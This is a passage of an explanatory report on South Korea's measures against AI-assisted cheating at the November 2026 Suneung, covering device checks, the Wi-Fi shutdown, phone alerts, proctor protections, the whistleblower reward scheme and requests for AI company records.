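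Better devices also misread questions. At an optical store in Seoul, AI glasses answered four mock mathematics questions in under ten seconds, but they sometimes failed to read a question or stopped responding (Jung (2026), in *[COVER STORY] AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*). In June a technology blogger used AI glasses to finish a mock Suneung paper in 18 minutes with one wrong answer, caused by a scanning error. This account comes from 都市快报's *韩国一网红博主利用AI眼镜，仅用18分钟答完一份高考模拟卷，只答错一题* (2026), which retells a Korean newspaper report.

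A few such errors can lower a candidate's grade. The estimated cut-off for the top grade in mathematics with probability and statistics was 89, and missing three four-point questions leaves a score of 88. A strong candidate might notice that an answer makes no sense, but the weaker candidates who depend most on the model would copy it.

A photograph of the English paper does not include the recording for the 17 listening questions, and Jung's test of the three services left those questions out. In any subject, a candidate who relied on the model and lost the connection would have to finish the paper unaided, with less time than everyone else.

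## What did the government change for exam day?

Before the tax accountant confessed, the exam-day plan dealt mainly with smart glasses. *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) described the plan on 11 November. The education ministry would post one person trained to recognise the glasses at each test site. Proctors would have no radio-frequency detectors, though the ministry was considering them for 2027. If a proctor became suspicious before a paper, the candidate would put the glasses on the desk for the specialist to inspect. If a proctor became suspicious during a paper, the inspection would wait until the end, which would spare honest candidates an interruption but also let a cheat finish the paper.

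On 16 November, the day after the confession, Prime Minister Han Sung-sook set up a cross-government emergency team and asked the science ministry to look into shutting off public Wi-Fi at the test sites. By then the government had decided to inspect every pair of glasses, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates* (2026). Most of the other measures followed a day later.

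### The seventeenth of November

Han chaired a cabinet meeting in Seoul and promised more proctors, checks of every candidate's glasses and watch, and close inspection of collars, sleeves and buttons. The presidential office formed its own task force and put its whole staff on emergency duty until the exam. The task force would also consider longer-term changes to national exams.

In the afternoon Han presented the full package in a televised address. *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)* (안 and 서, 2026) lists each measure. Ministers and officials then took questions. Vice Education Minister Choi Eun-ok said the government had considered postponing the exam. But the question setters were already in isolation and the papers had almost reached the schools. A delay could have lasted two weeks at most, and Choi thought the damage to university admissions would outweigh whatever the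 government could improve in that time.

At 19:30 Korean time Lee held a video meeting with Han and the education, science and interior ministers from Manila, where he was attending a summit of South-East Asian countries. Yonhap's *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026) quotes Lee calling the Suneung "a symbol of fairness and a ladder of opportunity". Afterwards he announced further orders on X, asking officials to consider phone alerts during the exam as well as before it, a reward for reports of cheating, and a law requiring AI companies to hand over records.

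The inspections, the extra staff, the Wi-Fi shutdown and a single phone alert therefore came from Han's government, while the alerts during the exam were Lee's idea. The education ministry also added a rule about pencils on 18 November.

| Measure | What it was meant to stop | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of all glasses and watches | Photographing questions, receiving answers | Government on 16 November (glasses); Han on 17 November (watches) |
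| Stickers on buttons, checks of sleeves and collars | Photographing questions | Han, 17 November |
| Only black pencils from home | Photographing questions, sending them out | Education ministry, 18 November |
| Bags in the corridor | Reaching a hidden device | Han, 17 November |
| Metal detectors for suspicious cases | Carrying any device | Han, 17 November |
| Public Wi-Fi off | Sending questions, receiving answers | Han, 16–17 November |
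| Logging of unusual signals | Escaping detection after the exam | Han, 17 November |
| Phone alert before the first paper | Keeping a phone that is switched on | Han, 17 November |
| Phone alerts at unannounced times | The same, for the rest of the day | Lee, 17 November |

None of these measures changes the AI models. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said it would be hard for global companies to build a filter or adjust a model for South Korea alone, so the government asked them to help with investigations afterwards.

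### Glasses, buttons and pencils

Under Han's plan, proctors would use the half-hour between the 08:10 entry deadline and the Korean paper to collect all electronic devices, switched off, and inspect every candidate. Candidates would put their glasses on the desk, roll up both sleeves and show their collars and buttons. Proctors would repeat the full inspection before the third period, and would look at the glasses candidates were wearing in every period.

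Choi Eun-ok thought 30 minutes was enough. In a full room of 28, two proctors who did nothing else would have about two minutes for each candidate:

2 × 30 minutes ÷ 28 ≈ 2.1 minutes.

That is enough time to look at a pair of glasses, but the proctors also had to collect the phones and hand out the papers. One teacher told reporters there would not be enough time for the stickers, the glasses and everything else.

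The stickers covered the lens of any camera hidden in a button. Candidates were to take them from the teacher's desk on the way in and put one on every button on their clothes, and proctors would replace any that fell off. Han advised candidates to avoid clothes with buttons. Local education offices also advised against hooded tops and accessories. The stickers are cheap and don't require proctors to recognise a camera, but they don't block cameras hidden elsewhere.

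The Seoul education office bought stickers for all its sites, but some other regions supplied none, so schools there had to find their own the day before the exam.

The pencil rule, which came on the same day, allowed candidates to bring only black pencils and banned even their own marker pens and erasers. The ministry reasonably worried that tiny cameras and transmitters could be disguised as stationery, since proctors do not normally take pens apart. Candidates flooded online forums and the exam website with questions, according to 방 (2026), in *조모상 휴가 교사 감독관 차출 요청 등 졸속 대응 비판 쇄도*. Some feared that the pens and correction tape handed out would be better in one region than in another. Others asked what would happen if a mechanical pencil broke.

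The late changes bothered candidates more than any single rule. In Park (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears*, an 18-year-old said the rules kept changing until he no longer knew what to pack. Another candidate said the government didn't seem to have a plan for AI-assisted cheating, but he still followed the advice and wore no buttons except on his coat.

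### Bags and the power to search

Proctors had far less power to search than the list of inspections suggests. Jang Dong-hyuk, the opposition leader, pointed out that they could not look inside a bag without the candidate's consent and could not do body searches at all. Choi Eun-ok largely agreed. *수능 시험장 전파 차단 불가능⋯스마트폰 원천 분리* (안 and 서, 2026) transcribes a question session in which a reporter asked why the government would not use metal detectors on everyone. Choi answered that lunch boxes and keys would set them off, and that opening bags or searching bodies required a legal basis.

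Staff would therefore use a detector only if a candidate behaved suspiciously, after calling the candidate to the site's exam office. Detectors are of little use for checking glasses because many ordinary frames contain metal, as a teacher in Cheongju had told Jung.

Proctors had no power to search bags, but they wouldn't need to if candidates couldn't reach the bags during the paper. Han said staff would put the bags as far away as they could while still letting candidates fetch a book during breaks. Staff would also find it easier to hear a phone ringing in a bag, and to check for wireless signals, in the corridor than in a full exam room.

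The penalty for simple possession was a voided result, which also partly made up for the missing power. It gave candidates a strong reason to check their bags for forgotten phones before 08:40.

### About 64 staff per site

The government added some 8,400 people to the proctors it already had. Spread evenly over the 1,312 sites, this gives:

| Staff | Total | Per site |
|---|---|---|
| Proctors already assigned | 75,000 | 57.2 |
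| Extra staff for smart devices | 1,800 | 1.4 |
| Extra corridor proctors | 6,600 | 5.0 |
| All | 83,400 | 63.6 |

The increase was about 11%. The average site had 421 registered candidates, enough to fill 15 rooms, so each extra corridor proctor had about three rooms to cover. Corridor staff could watch the bags, listen for phones and check for signals, but they couldn't see much of what candidates were doing at their desks.

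Officials considered raising the number of proctors in each room from two to four. Han said they decided against it because more adults would make candidates more tense. The extra proctors might have caught a candidate handling a device, although the proctors in the tax accountant exam were close to the person cheating and noticed nothing.

Finding 8,400 people in two days was hard. An official at a teachers' organisation said schools were calling up teachers who were ill or whose own children were taking the exam. The official had also heard of a teacher who was on leave after a grandmother's death and had to work without training. The Seoul education office trained its new corridor proctors by video call on the afternoon before the exam. Briefings for the regular proctors were due to continue until the early hours of exam day.

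### Wi-Fi off, mobile networks on

South Korea's three mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, shut off public Wi-Fi within 100 metres of every test site. According to *수능 D-1, 시험장 반경 100m 와이파이 전면 차단... AI 부정행위 막는다* (홍, 2026), the shutdown ran from 18:00 on 18 November to 18:00 on exam day. The carriers turned off the access points' signals remotely or cut their power.

The Wi-Fi shutdown ended 15 minutes after the last standard paper. Some candidates with disabilities get 1.5 to 1.7 times the usual exam time, so those taking every section would still have been writing when the Wi-Fi came back, unless their sites kept it off longer.

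The shutdown left mobile networks running, which was a bigger gap. A phone can get online through 4G or 5G and share that connection with glasses or another device over Bluetooth. Private routers and phone hotspots also kept working. Choi Eun-seok, an opposition spokesman, asked how cutting Wi-Fi alone could stop cheating, and said the government should test whether its measures worked before adding more.

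Bae replied that blocking mobile signals was impossible with current technology, which was too strong, since jammers exist and some countries cut mobile internet during exams. 안 (2026), in *[AI 커닝 파장] 이통사, 수능시험장 와이파이 차단할 듯⋯"LTE·5G는 차단 어려워*, explains that a mobile mast covers more than one school, so switching it off would cut off the neighbours too, and that Article 29 of the Radio Waves Act allows jammers only in exceptional cases of public safety, such as military and counter-terrorism operations. A teacher in Incheon who favoured blocking signals told Jung that it could also disrupt the network schools need to run the exam.

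The government sought to keep phones away from candidates so that they couldn't use the mobile network. The Wi-Fi shutdown blocked another way to get online, for instance through a device that had Wi-Fi but no mobile connection. The shutdown was cheap and harmed hardly anyone, but it would not have stopped a candidate who had kept a working phone from getting online.

Staff also looked for unusual Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. Han said on 20 November that they had recorded the suspicious ones, and that the government would analyse them and send likely cases to the police (김, 2026, *끝이 아니다…한성숙 "수능 의심되는 신호 다 기록해놨다"*). Such a log can show that a hotspot was active near a certain room during the mathematics paper, but not whose it was. In a city it will also include phones and routers in neighbouring flats. Switching off the public Wi-Fi should have helped a little, because it left fewer unrelated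 signals to sort through. A device with its own mobile connection would not appear in a log of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals.

### An earthquake alarm for hidden phones

South Korea has three levels of emergency text message. People can block the two lower levels, but the highest makes a sound even when a phone is in silent mode, as long as the phone is on. The sound lasts 10.5 seconds unless the owner stops it sooner. The interior ministry said nearly all phones would receive the highest-level message, with exceptions such as old 3G models.

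The government normally reserves this alert level for earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, air raids, nuclear attacks and disasters that could kill many people. It had sent only 16 such alerts since 2020. Exam cheating doesn't qualify, so officials relied on Article 12 of the alert rules, which lets an agency request a message outside the usual criteria. The education ministry would choose the time, and the interior ministry would approve and send the alert.

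Han had announced one phone alert, between 08:25 and 08:30, when corridor proctors would listen for any phone that candidates had not handed in. She admitted that the idea had divided the government because everyone in the country would get the alert, but said officials had found no other practical way to detect hidden phones.

Lee's order addressed an obvious weakness of sending an alert at a known time. An interior ministry official told the news agency Yonhap that there would be no point in further alerts if people knew when they were coming. Lee argued that surprise alerts would deter cheating. "Would even the boldest student risk getting dragged out during the test" by a ringing phone, he asked on X, as translated by Kim (2026) in *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating*. Deterrence is probably the best argument for the surprise alerts, because a candidate who knows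 that a phone may ring at any moment has to keep it off all day, and a phone that is off can't send questions to an AI model.

Critics raised several objections, which 채 (2026) sets out in *이 대통령 한마디에 내일 수능시험 중 벌어지는 일*:

- A sudden alarm could startle candidates in the middle of a difficult question.
- Candidates with disabilities have different exam times and breaks, so an alert that falls in a break for most people may interrupt a paper for them.
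- People outside the exam halls might take an unexpected alarm for a real disaster.

Lee answered the first objection in a reply to a user on X. He said that if a phone rang and proctors had to remove its owner, the room could get the lost time back at the end. He expected two or three minutes to be enough unless several phones rang. On 18 November an education ministry official confirmed that the ministry was looking into the idea. Extra time would make up for the minutes proctors spent dealing with a candidate, but it would not help someone who lost their train of thought and took a while to recover. Rooms would also finish at different times, for reasons the candidates could not control.

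The government offered less on the other two points. The interior ministry official said it was important that no innocent people suffer and expected the education ministry to take this into account. On 18 November, Han asked the public to put up with the inconvenience for the sake of a fair exam.

In the end, the government sent three alerts, one before the Korean paper, one right after the English paper and one during Korean history (김, 2026, *삐~" 수능 재난문자에 49명 걸렸다…어떻게 되나*). For most candidates, then, only the third interrupted a paper. Korean history was probably the least harmful paper to interrupt, because its grades do not depend on how other candidates do.

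Lee told his staff on 20 November that he had expected the alerts to make people furious, and was grateful that they had found them amusing instead. But the three alerts in one day added almost a fifth to the number sent since 2020. If people come to associate the sound with an exam, some may react more slowly to an earthquake.

### The risk of accusing the wrong person

Smart glasses often look like ordinary glasses with thick frames, so candidates who wore thick frames were the most likely to attract suspicion. One final-year student with horn-rimmed glasses told Park he was worried about being falsely accused and had heard of others switching to metal frames. He thought the measures were insufficient, but said a week's delay without proper measures would only have produced more cheaters.

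The Cheongju teacher worried about the same thing from the student's side. In an exam where one question can decide the outcome, suspicion alone is a heavy burden for a student. Checking everyone's glasses reduces this burden because nobody needs to feel singled out, but the problem returns when a proctor asks one candidate to come to the exam office.

Jang made this a political issue, writing on 17 November that a mistaken accusation would hurt an innocent candidate and could lead to mass lawsuits. He said the education minister's only answer was to shield proctors from liability, and asked who would take responsibility for the candidate. Han promised careful supervision so that anxiety about the checks would not affect anyone's score. After the exam, the ministry said a review board would decide penalties and deal with objections before the results came out on 11 December. Even if the board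 restores a candidate's score, the candidate will still have lost the half-hour spent arguing with a proctor.

Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok accepted that some people would call the whole package an overreaction, but argued that an unfair Suneung would do more damage than a disaster and said "we believe we are in a situation where excessive measures are necessary". This may be right about the stakes, but it does not show that any particular measure works. Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin was more candid on that point, saying he could not guarantee that proctors would detect all AI-assisted cheating.

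### What teachers were asked to do, and what they were promised

Choi Kyo-jin had already annoyed teachers with a similar admission on 16 November, when a lawmaker asked whether he could catch a cheat himself and he answered that he probably couldn't, mentioning his age. A teachers' union in Incheon replied that the ministry should not leave the job to proctors and called for specialised detection equipment, as 홍 (2026) reports in *“못 잡겠다” 교육부 장관 발언에... 교사노조 “책임 떠넘기지 마라”*. Two national unions had asked for concrete instructions on devices other than smart glasses, according to 최 (2026) in *'수능 D-3' 감독 교사들 "AI커닝, 구체적 지침 달라…시험제도 근본적 개선도 필요*. They also wanted the ministry to do more than tell teachers to be careful.

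In an October poll by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, 82.3% of middle and high school teachers said it would be hard to identify a candidate with smart glasses under the procedures then in place. The union had an interest in a high number, and the poll came before the crackdown, so it is weak evidence about the later measures. But most of those measures still relied on teachers to spot cheating, and proctors now also had to notice whether a candidate kept touching a collar or some other item. One proctor said the rules had changed so often in a few days that even the teachers were confused.

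The ruling party's youth committee then made things worse by opening a centre for reports of AI-assisted cheating that included poor supervision as a category. The three main teachers' organisations accused the party of shifting responsibility for a national exam onto individual teachers. The committee renamed the category "suggestions for improving the exam", but many proctors had already seen that the party was inviting complaints about them.

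Proctors had reason to fear complaints. Parents and candidates had sued them in earlier years, once after a proctor pointed out a problem with how a candidate was marking answers and once after one found a phone. Some proctors also faced verbal abuse and one-person protests, according to 서울신문's *잡으면 소송, 놔두면 커닝… 수능 감독관들의 딜레마* (2026).

The government made a series of promises to address this:

- On 16 November Choi Kyo-jin said the ministry would protect proctors who faced complaints or lawsuits over checks for smart devices.
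- On 18 November the government and the ruling party confirmed plans for a legal immunity clause and help with lawsuits, as 한 (2026), in *수능 D-1, 'AI 부정행위' 대응 총력전 …고위당정 추가 개최*, reports.
- On exam day Choi Eun-ok said the government would bear all responsibility, so that proctors who did their job properly would not suffer for it.
- On 24 November the ministry announced a team of six to investigate cheating at the exam and support proctors, according to 황 (2026), in *수능 부정행위 전담팀 띄운 교육부…제보 조사·감독관 보호 나선다*.

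Liability insurance also covered about 100,000 exam staff, with cover of 200 million won (about $150,000) according to the headline of 이데일리's *일반 안경인데 왜 잡아" 소송 우려…수능 감독관들 '2억 보험' 들었다* (2026). The insurance was the promise most useful to proctors on exam day, 19 November, because the immunity clause still needed a change in the law.

Money does not solve the whole problem. In one case, during an ordinary school exam in the city of Yangju, a teacher caught a student who had hidden a phone under her clothes, and the parents filed a criminal complaint accusing the teacher of sexual harassment and child abuse. Police cleared the teacher. But the local education office did not accept that the complaint had violated the teacher's rights, according to 채 (2026), in *가슴에 휴대폰 숨기고 시험 보던 여고생, 부정행위 걸리자... 양주서 벌어진 일*.

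## How does the 100 million won reward work, and does paying for reports help?

Tip-offs can come weeks after the exam from people who were never in the hall, while proctors can catch cheating only during the exam. Lee proposed paying for tip-offs in a post on X on 17 November, after his video meeting from Manila. He also told anyone still planning to cheat, in Yonhap's translation, "Do not ruin your life by needlessly gambling on a stroke of luck."

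### "Over" or "up to" 100 million won?

The government took six days to settle the amount. On 18 November, it and the ruling party promised to "actively review" a reward. That evening, the prime minister's office named a sum but presented Lee's minimum as a maximum. *수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 1건당 최소 1억 원”…오늘(21일) 이 대통령이 올린 글* (손, 2026) sets out the statements up to 21 November. The last row of the table gives the final terms from the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), the agency that protects whistleblowers and runs the scheme.

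| Date | Who | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Lee | 100 million won or more per case, rising with the number of cheaters |
| 18 November | Prime minister's office | Up to 100 million won |
| 19 November | ACRC | Up to 100 million won per report |
| 21 November | Lee | At least 100 million won per case, in principle rising with the number of cheaters |
| 23 November | ACRC | At least 100 million won, rising by 100 million per cheater to a ceiling of 500 million |

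Newspapers that described the reward as "over" 100 million won and those that wrote "up to" could both be right, depending on whom they were quoting. Yonhap wrote "over 100 million won" on 17 November because Lee had used that wording. On exam day, 이데일리's *수능 끝나도 부정행위 추적…신고 포상금 최대 1억원* (2026) used "up to", as the prime minister's office and the ACRC had. 홍 (2026), in *영어듣기 중 재난문자 울리면 선착순 1억?”... 李 수능 대책에 수험생들 분노*, mixed the two and attributed "up to" to Lee.

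The difference matters to anyone thinking of reporting a friend, because an agency that promises "up to" 100 million won can pay three million and still keep its promise. On 21 November, Lee linked to an article that said "up to" and wrote that the wording was wrong.

Accounts of the final terms also differ on what the 100 million won is for. The Korea Times' *Seoul to offer up to 500 million won* (2026) describes it as a payment for each tip-off that leads to the detection of a case. 이 (2026), in *권익위, 수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 '최대 5억' 지급*, says the ACRC adds 100 million won for each person caught. A report that exposes four people would earn 400 million won if the reward is per person, but perhaps only 100 million if it is per tip-off. The per-person account is probably right, because it matches both of Lee's posts.

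The offer changed in two other ways. Lee's first post covered only cheating with high-tech equipment, while the later terms cover cheating on the Suneung in general. At first he also spoke of reducing or waiving penalties for cheaters who report their partners, but on 21 November he mentioned only a reduction.

### Who gets paid, and when

People can report to the ACRC online, in person or by post for 61 days, from 20 November to 19 January. The results come out on 11 December, which leaves more than five weeks to report a classmate whose score seems suspiciously high.

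The ACRC promises to keep reporters' identities secret, reverse any retaliation and protect them if someone threatens them, according to *수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 최대 5억...“자수하며 공범 신고해도 전액 지급* (이, 2026). Secrecy is especially important when someone reports a small group of friends, because the group has few people to suspect.

A report can earn a reward only after investigators establish that someone cheated and the authorities impose a sanction or take legal action. A compensation committee at the ACRC then decides whether to pay and how much. 이데일리's *권익위에 ‘국가시험 부정행위 신고센터’…‘최대 5억’ 포상금 준다* (2026) gives the legal basis, an enforcement decree under the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act. The decree sets a ceiling of 500 million won. The committee considers how many people the report exposed, what sanctions they received and how much the case matters to society.

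Lee's guaranteed minimum is hard to reconcile with a committee that is supposed to weigh each case. At 100 million won each, rewarding reports of the 102 or so cases of writing after the final bell in November 2025 would have cost about 10.2 billion won. The committee would presumably refuse to pay 100 million won for a report of such a minor violation, but the minimum would prevent it from offering less.

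The total cost therefore depends mainly on how the committee treats minor violations. The ministry counted six cases of serious cheating at the November 2026 exam. If a different person had reported each one, the rewards would have cost 600 million won, a trivial amount for a national government.

The maximum reward is not unusual for South Korea. In 2025 the election authorities offered up to 500 million won for reports of election crimes, and the National Tax Service offered up to four billion won for reports of tax evasion. The state can pay for good tax reports out of the money they bring in, but exam reports bring in none. The minimum reward is more unusual, since most reporting rewards only have a maximum. At the average spending on private tuition in 2023, 100 million won would pay for about 19 years of lessons.

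### One confessor and several accomplices

A cheater who confesses and names accomplices gets a reduced penalty and the full reward. In outline,

reward = 100 million won × number of cheaters caught through the report, up to 500 million won.

Suppose a candidate cheated with three others and reports them. If the authorities confirm all three cases, the reward is 300 million won, assuming that the confessor's own case does not count. With six accomplices, the reward would be 500 million won, the maximum, instead of 600 million. The confessor could therefore leave out one of the six, such as a close friend, without losing money, but would risk losing the reduced penalty if investigators found out.

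The money changes the decision more than the reduced penalty does. A reduced penalty only appeals to a cheater who expects to get caught. Let p be the chance of getting caught after staying silent, and V the value of the university place that the cheater would otherwise keep. Confessing is then the better choice, in purely financial terms, if

reward − reduced penalty > (1 − p) × V − p × full penalty.

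Without a reward, a cheater who is sure of getting away with it (p = 0) has no reason to confess. With a reward of 300 million won, even this cheater gains by confessing if their university place is worth less to them than the reward minus the reduced penalty. Many families would value a place at a top medical school at far more than that. But someone who cheated and still did badly has little to lose by confessing, and may know exactly which other cheaters did better.

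The accomplices have the same offer, which raises p. If each of three accomplices has a 10% chance of talking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 27% (1 − 0.9³). With six it is 47%. The reward should therefore make large groups much riskier than small ones, and it might stop some from forming. It came too late to do much of this for the November 2026 exam. Candidates had Lee's outline two days before the exam, and the ACRC published its terms four days after the exam.

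The size of the penalty reduction will also matter. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets courts reduce or waive the sentence for a whistleblower's own crime, but someone who confesses to cheating would still expect to lose their exam result. 김 (2026), in *[속보] 정부, 내일 즉시 수능 부정행위 제보 '1억 포상금' 적용 추진*, reports that the government also wanted universities to expel students who had cheated. Those already at university would want to know whether the reduction covers expulsion before confessing.

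### The cheat who worked alone

All this assumes there is an accomplice to name. A person who cheats alone with an AI model can confess, but has nobody to report and so can't collect a reward. If the top scorer in the tax accountant case had no helper, a reward could have worked only by getting someone he told, or someone who guessed, to report him.

Equipment sellers may be the exception, because someone who sells miniature cameras to exam candidates may know several lone cheats who have never met. A seller with five customers in the exam could in theory collect the maximum reward by reporting them, though a seller who had helped them cheat would also be confessing to a part in it. The other likely sources are parents, flatmates and former partners. The reward has to outweigh their loyalty to the cheat, and a reduced penalty gives them no reason to report because they haven't done anything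 wrong.

### Objections

Candidates and parents objected within hours of Lee's first post. One user of a candidates' forum said that, with 100 million won on offer, becoming the target of a witch hunt was a bigger worry than the cheating. Parents asked whether their children were going to the exam as candidates or as proctors. Candidates already had to cope with glasses checks and phone alarms, and the reward also gave them a reason to watch their neighbours.

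Officials answer the fear of false reports by saying that the ACRC pays only for confirmed cases. This removes most of the profit from inventing a story, but an honest mistake can do just as much harm. The accused person may face weeks of questions during university applications, while the reporter loses nothing if the suspicion is wrong. After the rumours about the law school test and other exams, candidates had good reason to worry about this.

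Another objection is that people could stage a case for the money. On 18 November a forum user described how two students with no plans to attend university could do this, with one cheating using a miniature camera and the other reporting it. When the maximum reward rose to 500 million won, people made more ambitious jokes. *친구랑 짜고 2억씩 나누자”... 수능 포상금 5억에 SNS 뒤집혔다* (김, 2026) quotes one person who proposed splitting the sum with a friend at 250 million won each, and another who would take exam day off work in 2027 to look for cheats, saying it beat most investments.

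The scheme would pay less than the jokers assumed. Two friends, one of whom cheats, would get 100 million won, or 50 million each. To reach the ceiling, they would need five people willing to get caught. 김 points out that the ACRC's committee has to approve each payment, and that a cheater faces a voided result, an exam ban and prosecution for obstruction of business. Someone who never wanted to go to university would not mind the first two penalties but would still worry about prosecution, which the prime minister's office says carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

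The offer to cheaters who confess makes staged cases harder to deal with. On a literal reading, someone who organises a group of cheats and then reports them is a cheater who has confessed and named accomplices. 이데일리's *내년엔 나도 수능 볼까"…부정행위 신고 5억 포상금에 '술렁'* (2026) notes that critics saw this as a loophole. The committee could refuse to pay organisers, but honest informants might then fear being treated as organisers too.

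Some people dislike seeing a cheat get rich. A confessor who names five accomplices would receive 500 million won, while a candidate who missed a university place because of the group would receive nothing. Lee justified the reward by the seriousness of the crime. A better justification is that members of a group are often the only people who can prove what it did, so the authorities might catch nobody without them. This supports a reduced penalty and some payment, but it isn't a reason for the payment to be so large.

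Finally, critics called the reward a publicity measure, including parents on one forum who said it was useless and meant only to calm public opinion. 정 (2026), in *[데스크 칼럼] 수능 포상금 5억원, 정부 책임에 매겨진 '가격표'*, an opinion column, observed that the state was offering this money to find exam candidates, rather than slush funds or organised crime, and was relying on the public to keep its own exam fair. Park Sung-joon, the ruling party's chief spokesman, answered earlier opposition criticism by saying that the situation was serious and that the opposition should propose alternatives, but he did not address whether the reward would work.

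### Research on rewards and leniency

The best evidence comes from companies, where several people usually know about the wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. US law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers from companies that defrauded it. This applies especially often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

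The 27-percentage-point gap is large, but rewards may not explain all of it, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways. American whistleblowers also need evidence strong enough for a lawsuit, which discourages weak claims. Filling in a form about a classmate's surprising score requires much less evidence.

The standard example of leniency comes from price-fixing cases. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has let the first member of a cartel that confesses avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used 20 years of cartel cases to estimate the effect. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller inferred their number from how discoveries rose and fell after the change. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. These figures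 depend on the model, but the pattern is what one would expect if cartel members had begun to distrust each other.

Korea's offer adds a reward to the leniency. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) compared leniency with and without rewards in a laboratory experiment in which participants set prices and could agree to keep them high. Leniency alone discouraged people from forming cartels, but the cartels that did form became more stable. With rewards, participants systematically reported their cartels, and prices fell to the competitive level. Deterrence weakened when the researchers excluded ringleaders from leniency, so closing the loophole for organisers may weaken deterrence in Korea too.

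A reward can also make people less willing to report illegal conduct. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found this in a survey of more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical cases. Someone who would have reported out of duty may not want to look like a paid informer. A reward of 100 million won is probably large enough to outweigh this for many people, but perhaps not for a student who would have to report a close friend.

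These studies support paying insiders as a way to break up groups. They are much weaker evidence about teenagers who sit one exam and then disperse, and they give little reason to expect that rewards would catch someone who cheated alone.

### The first 306 reports

By 25 November the education ministry's own report centre had received 306 reports. 김 (2026), in *포상금 1억원 내걸자... 수능 부정행위 신고 일주일 만에 306건*, gives the breakdown, which the ministry had supplied to the opposition lawmaker Kim Hee-jung:

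| Subject of the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online posts that hinted at cheating, traded equipment or shared methods | 128 | 41.8% |
| Suspected cheating | 78 | 25.5% |
| Suggestions, worries and general questions | 44 | 14.4% |
| Complaints about proctors or the running of the exam | 29 | 9.5% |
| Other | 27 | 8.8% |

Only about a quarter of the reports described suspected cheating. The posts may still be useful, since one advertisement for equipment could lead police to several buyers. The 29 complaints about proctors and how the exam was run suggest teachers were right to expect some of the blame.

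It is hard to know how many of these people reported because of the money, since news coverage was intense that week and some would have reported without a reward. The number of reports is a poor measure of success. The number of confirmed cases that proctors had missed would be a better one, but the ministry did not give that figure.

On 27 November Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok, who was running the ministry after Choi Kyo-jin's resignation, told a parliamentary committee that people whose reports to the centre proved correct would receive at least 100 million won. Officials had announced no payment by 28 November. An early payment was unlikely because the ACRC's committee has to wait for confirmed sanctions, and the exam's review board was still deciding on penalties.

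## What were AI companies asked to do, and can their records identify a cheater?

A person who cheats alone using AI has no accomplice to report them, but whoever runs the AI model may have records of its use. Large AI companies usually keep records such as the account, the time, the text of the request and any uploaded images. Two days before the exam, the government said it wanted to use these records.

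### What the government asked for

In her televised address on the afternoon of 17 November, Prime Minister Han said global technology companies had agreed to help with investigations after the exam if the authorities suspected someone of breaking the law, for instance by photographing the paper and checking the answers with AI (quoted in 문). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the companies' processing records would remain after the exam, so the authorities could review them once they had identified a cheater. Officials also planned to use phone companies' records and Wi-Fi connection logs, according to *정부 "그 기록까지 뒤져서 AI 커닝 끝까지 추적"* (채, 2026).

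Lee went further that evening. At the video meeting from Manila, he ordered a full check of cases in which someone had photographed the exam paper during the test and uploaded it to an AI service (임, *'AI 부정행위' 불안 속 수능*, 2026). In his post on X, he asked for all records of questions users had sent to AI with photos of the paper, and for a law on the matter (凤凰网, *李在明：举报高考AI作弊者奖励1亿韩元*, 2026). Han had described help with investigating suspects, while Lee wanted a search to find them. The two requests differ greatly in law and in how many people they affect, and the government never clearly chose between them.

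On 18 November the government and the ruling party took up the law, along with bills on penalties for cheats. Lim Ki-geun, the minister who coordinates government policy, said the government would actively review requiring AI companies to hand over, at its request, cases of people unlawfully asking for exam answers. He said the companies basically agreed that nobody should use AI this way. Park Sung-joon, the party's spokesman, said four big technology companies had promised to cooperate with requests for data, according to 한. Lee wanted the requirement to cover national licensing exams too.

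On 20 November, Lee extended the search to earlier exams, telling his senior aides that past cheating also needed a thorough investigation and severe punishment. Two days later, 손 (2026) reported in *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속* that the ministries would work with AI companies to examine uploads made during exam hours, and that the investigation would include the November 2025 Suneung.

### Four unnamed companies

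The government did not publicly name the four companies. Park told reporters to think of the four they would normally expect. 박 gives Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose help the government was seeking. 윤 (2026), in *부정행위 끝까지 추적… 입증 한계·AI 기업 협조가 변수*, discusses the operators of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic). These three are a reasonable guess, but the fourth company remains unidentified.

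All accounts of the promise come from the government or the ruling party. None of the companies appears to have publicly confirmed it or explained what it would hand over. By the end of November, there was no public report that any company had supplied data, and officials had not disclosed the scope of the cooperation or how the companies would deliver the records.

The promise may therefore be little more than normal practice, since large online services already respond to valid legal orders. Searching every user's uploads at a government's request would be a much bigger step, and nobody has shown that any of the four companies agreed to do that.

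### From an upload to a name

The Korean paper ran from 08:40 to 10:00 on 19 November. To find out whether anyone used AI in it, investigators would have to find the relevant uploads, rule out innocent ones, connect an account to a candidate and then look for other evidence.

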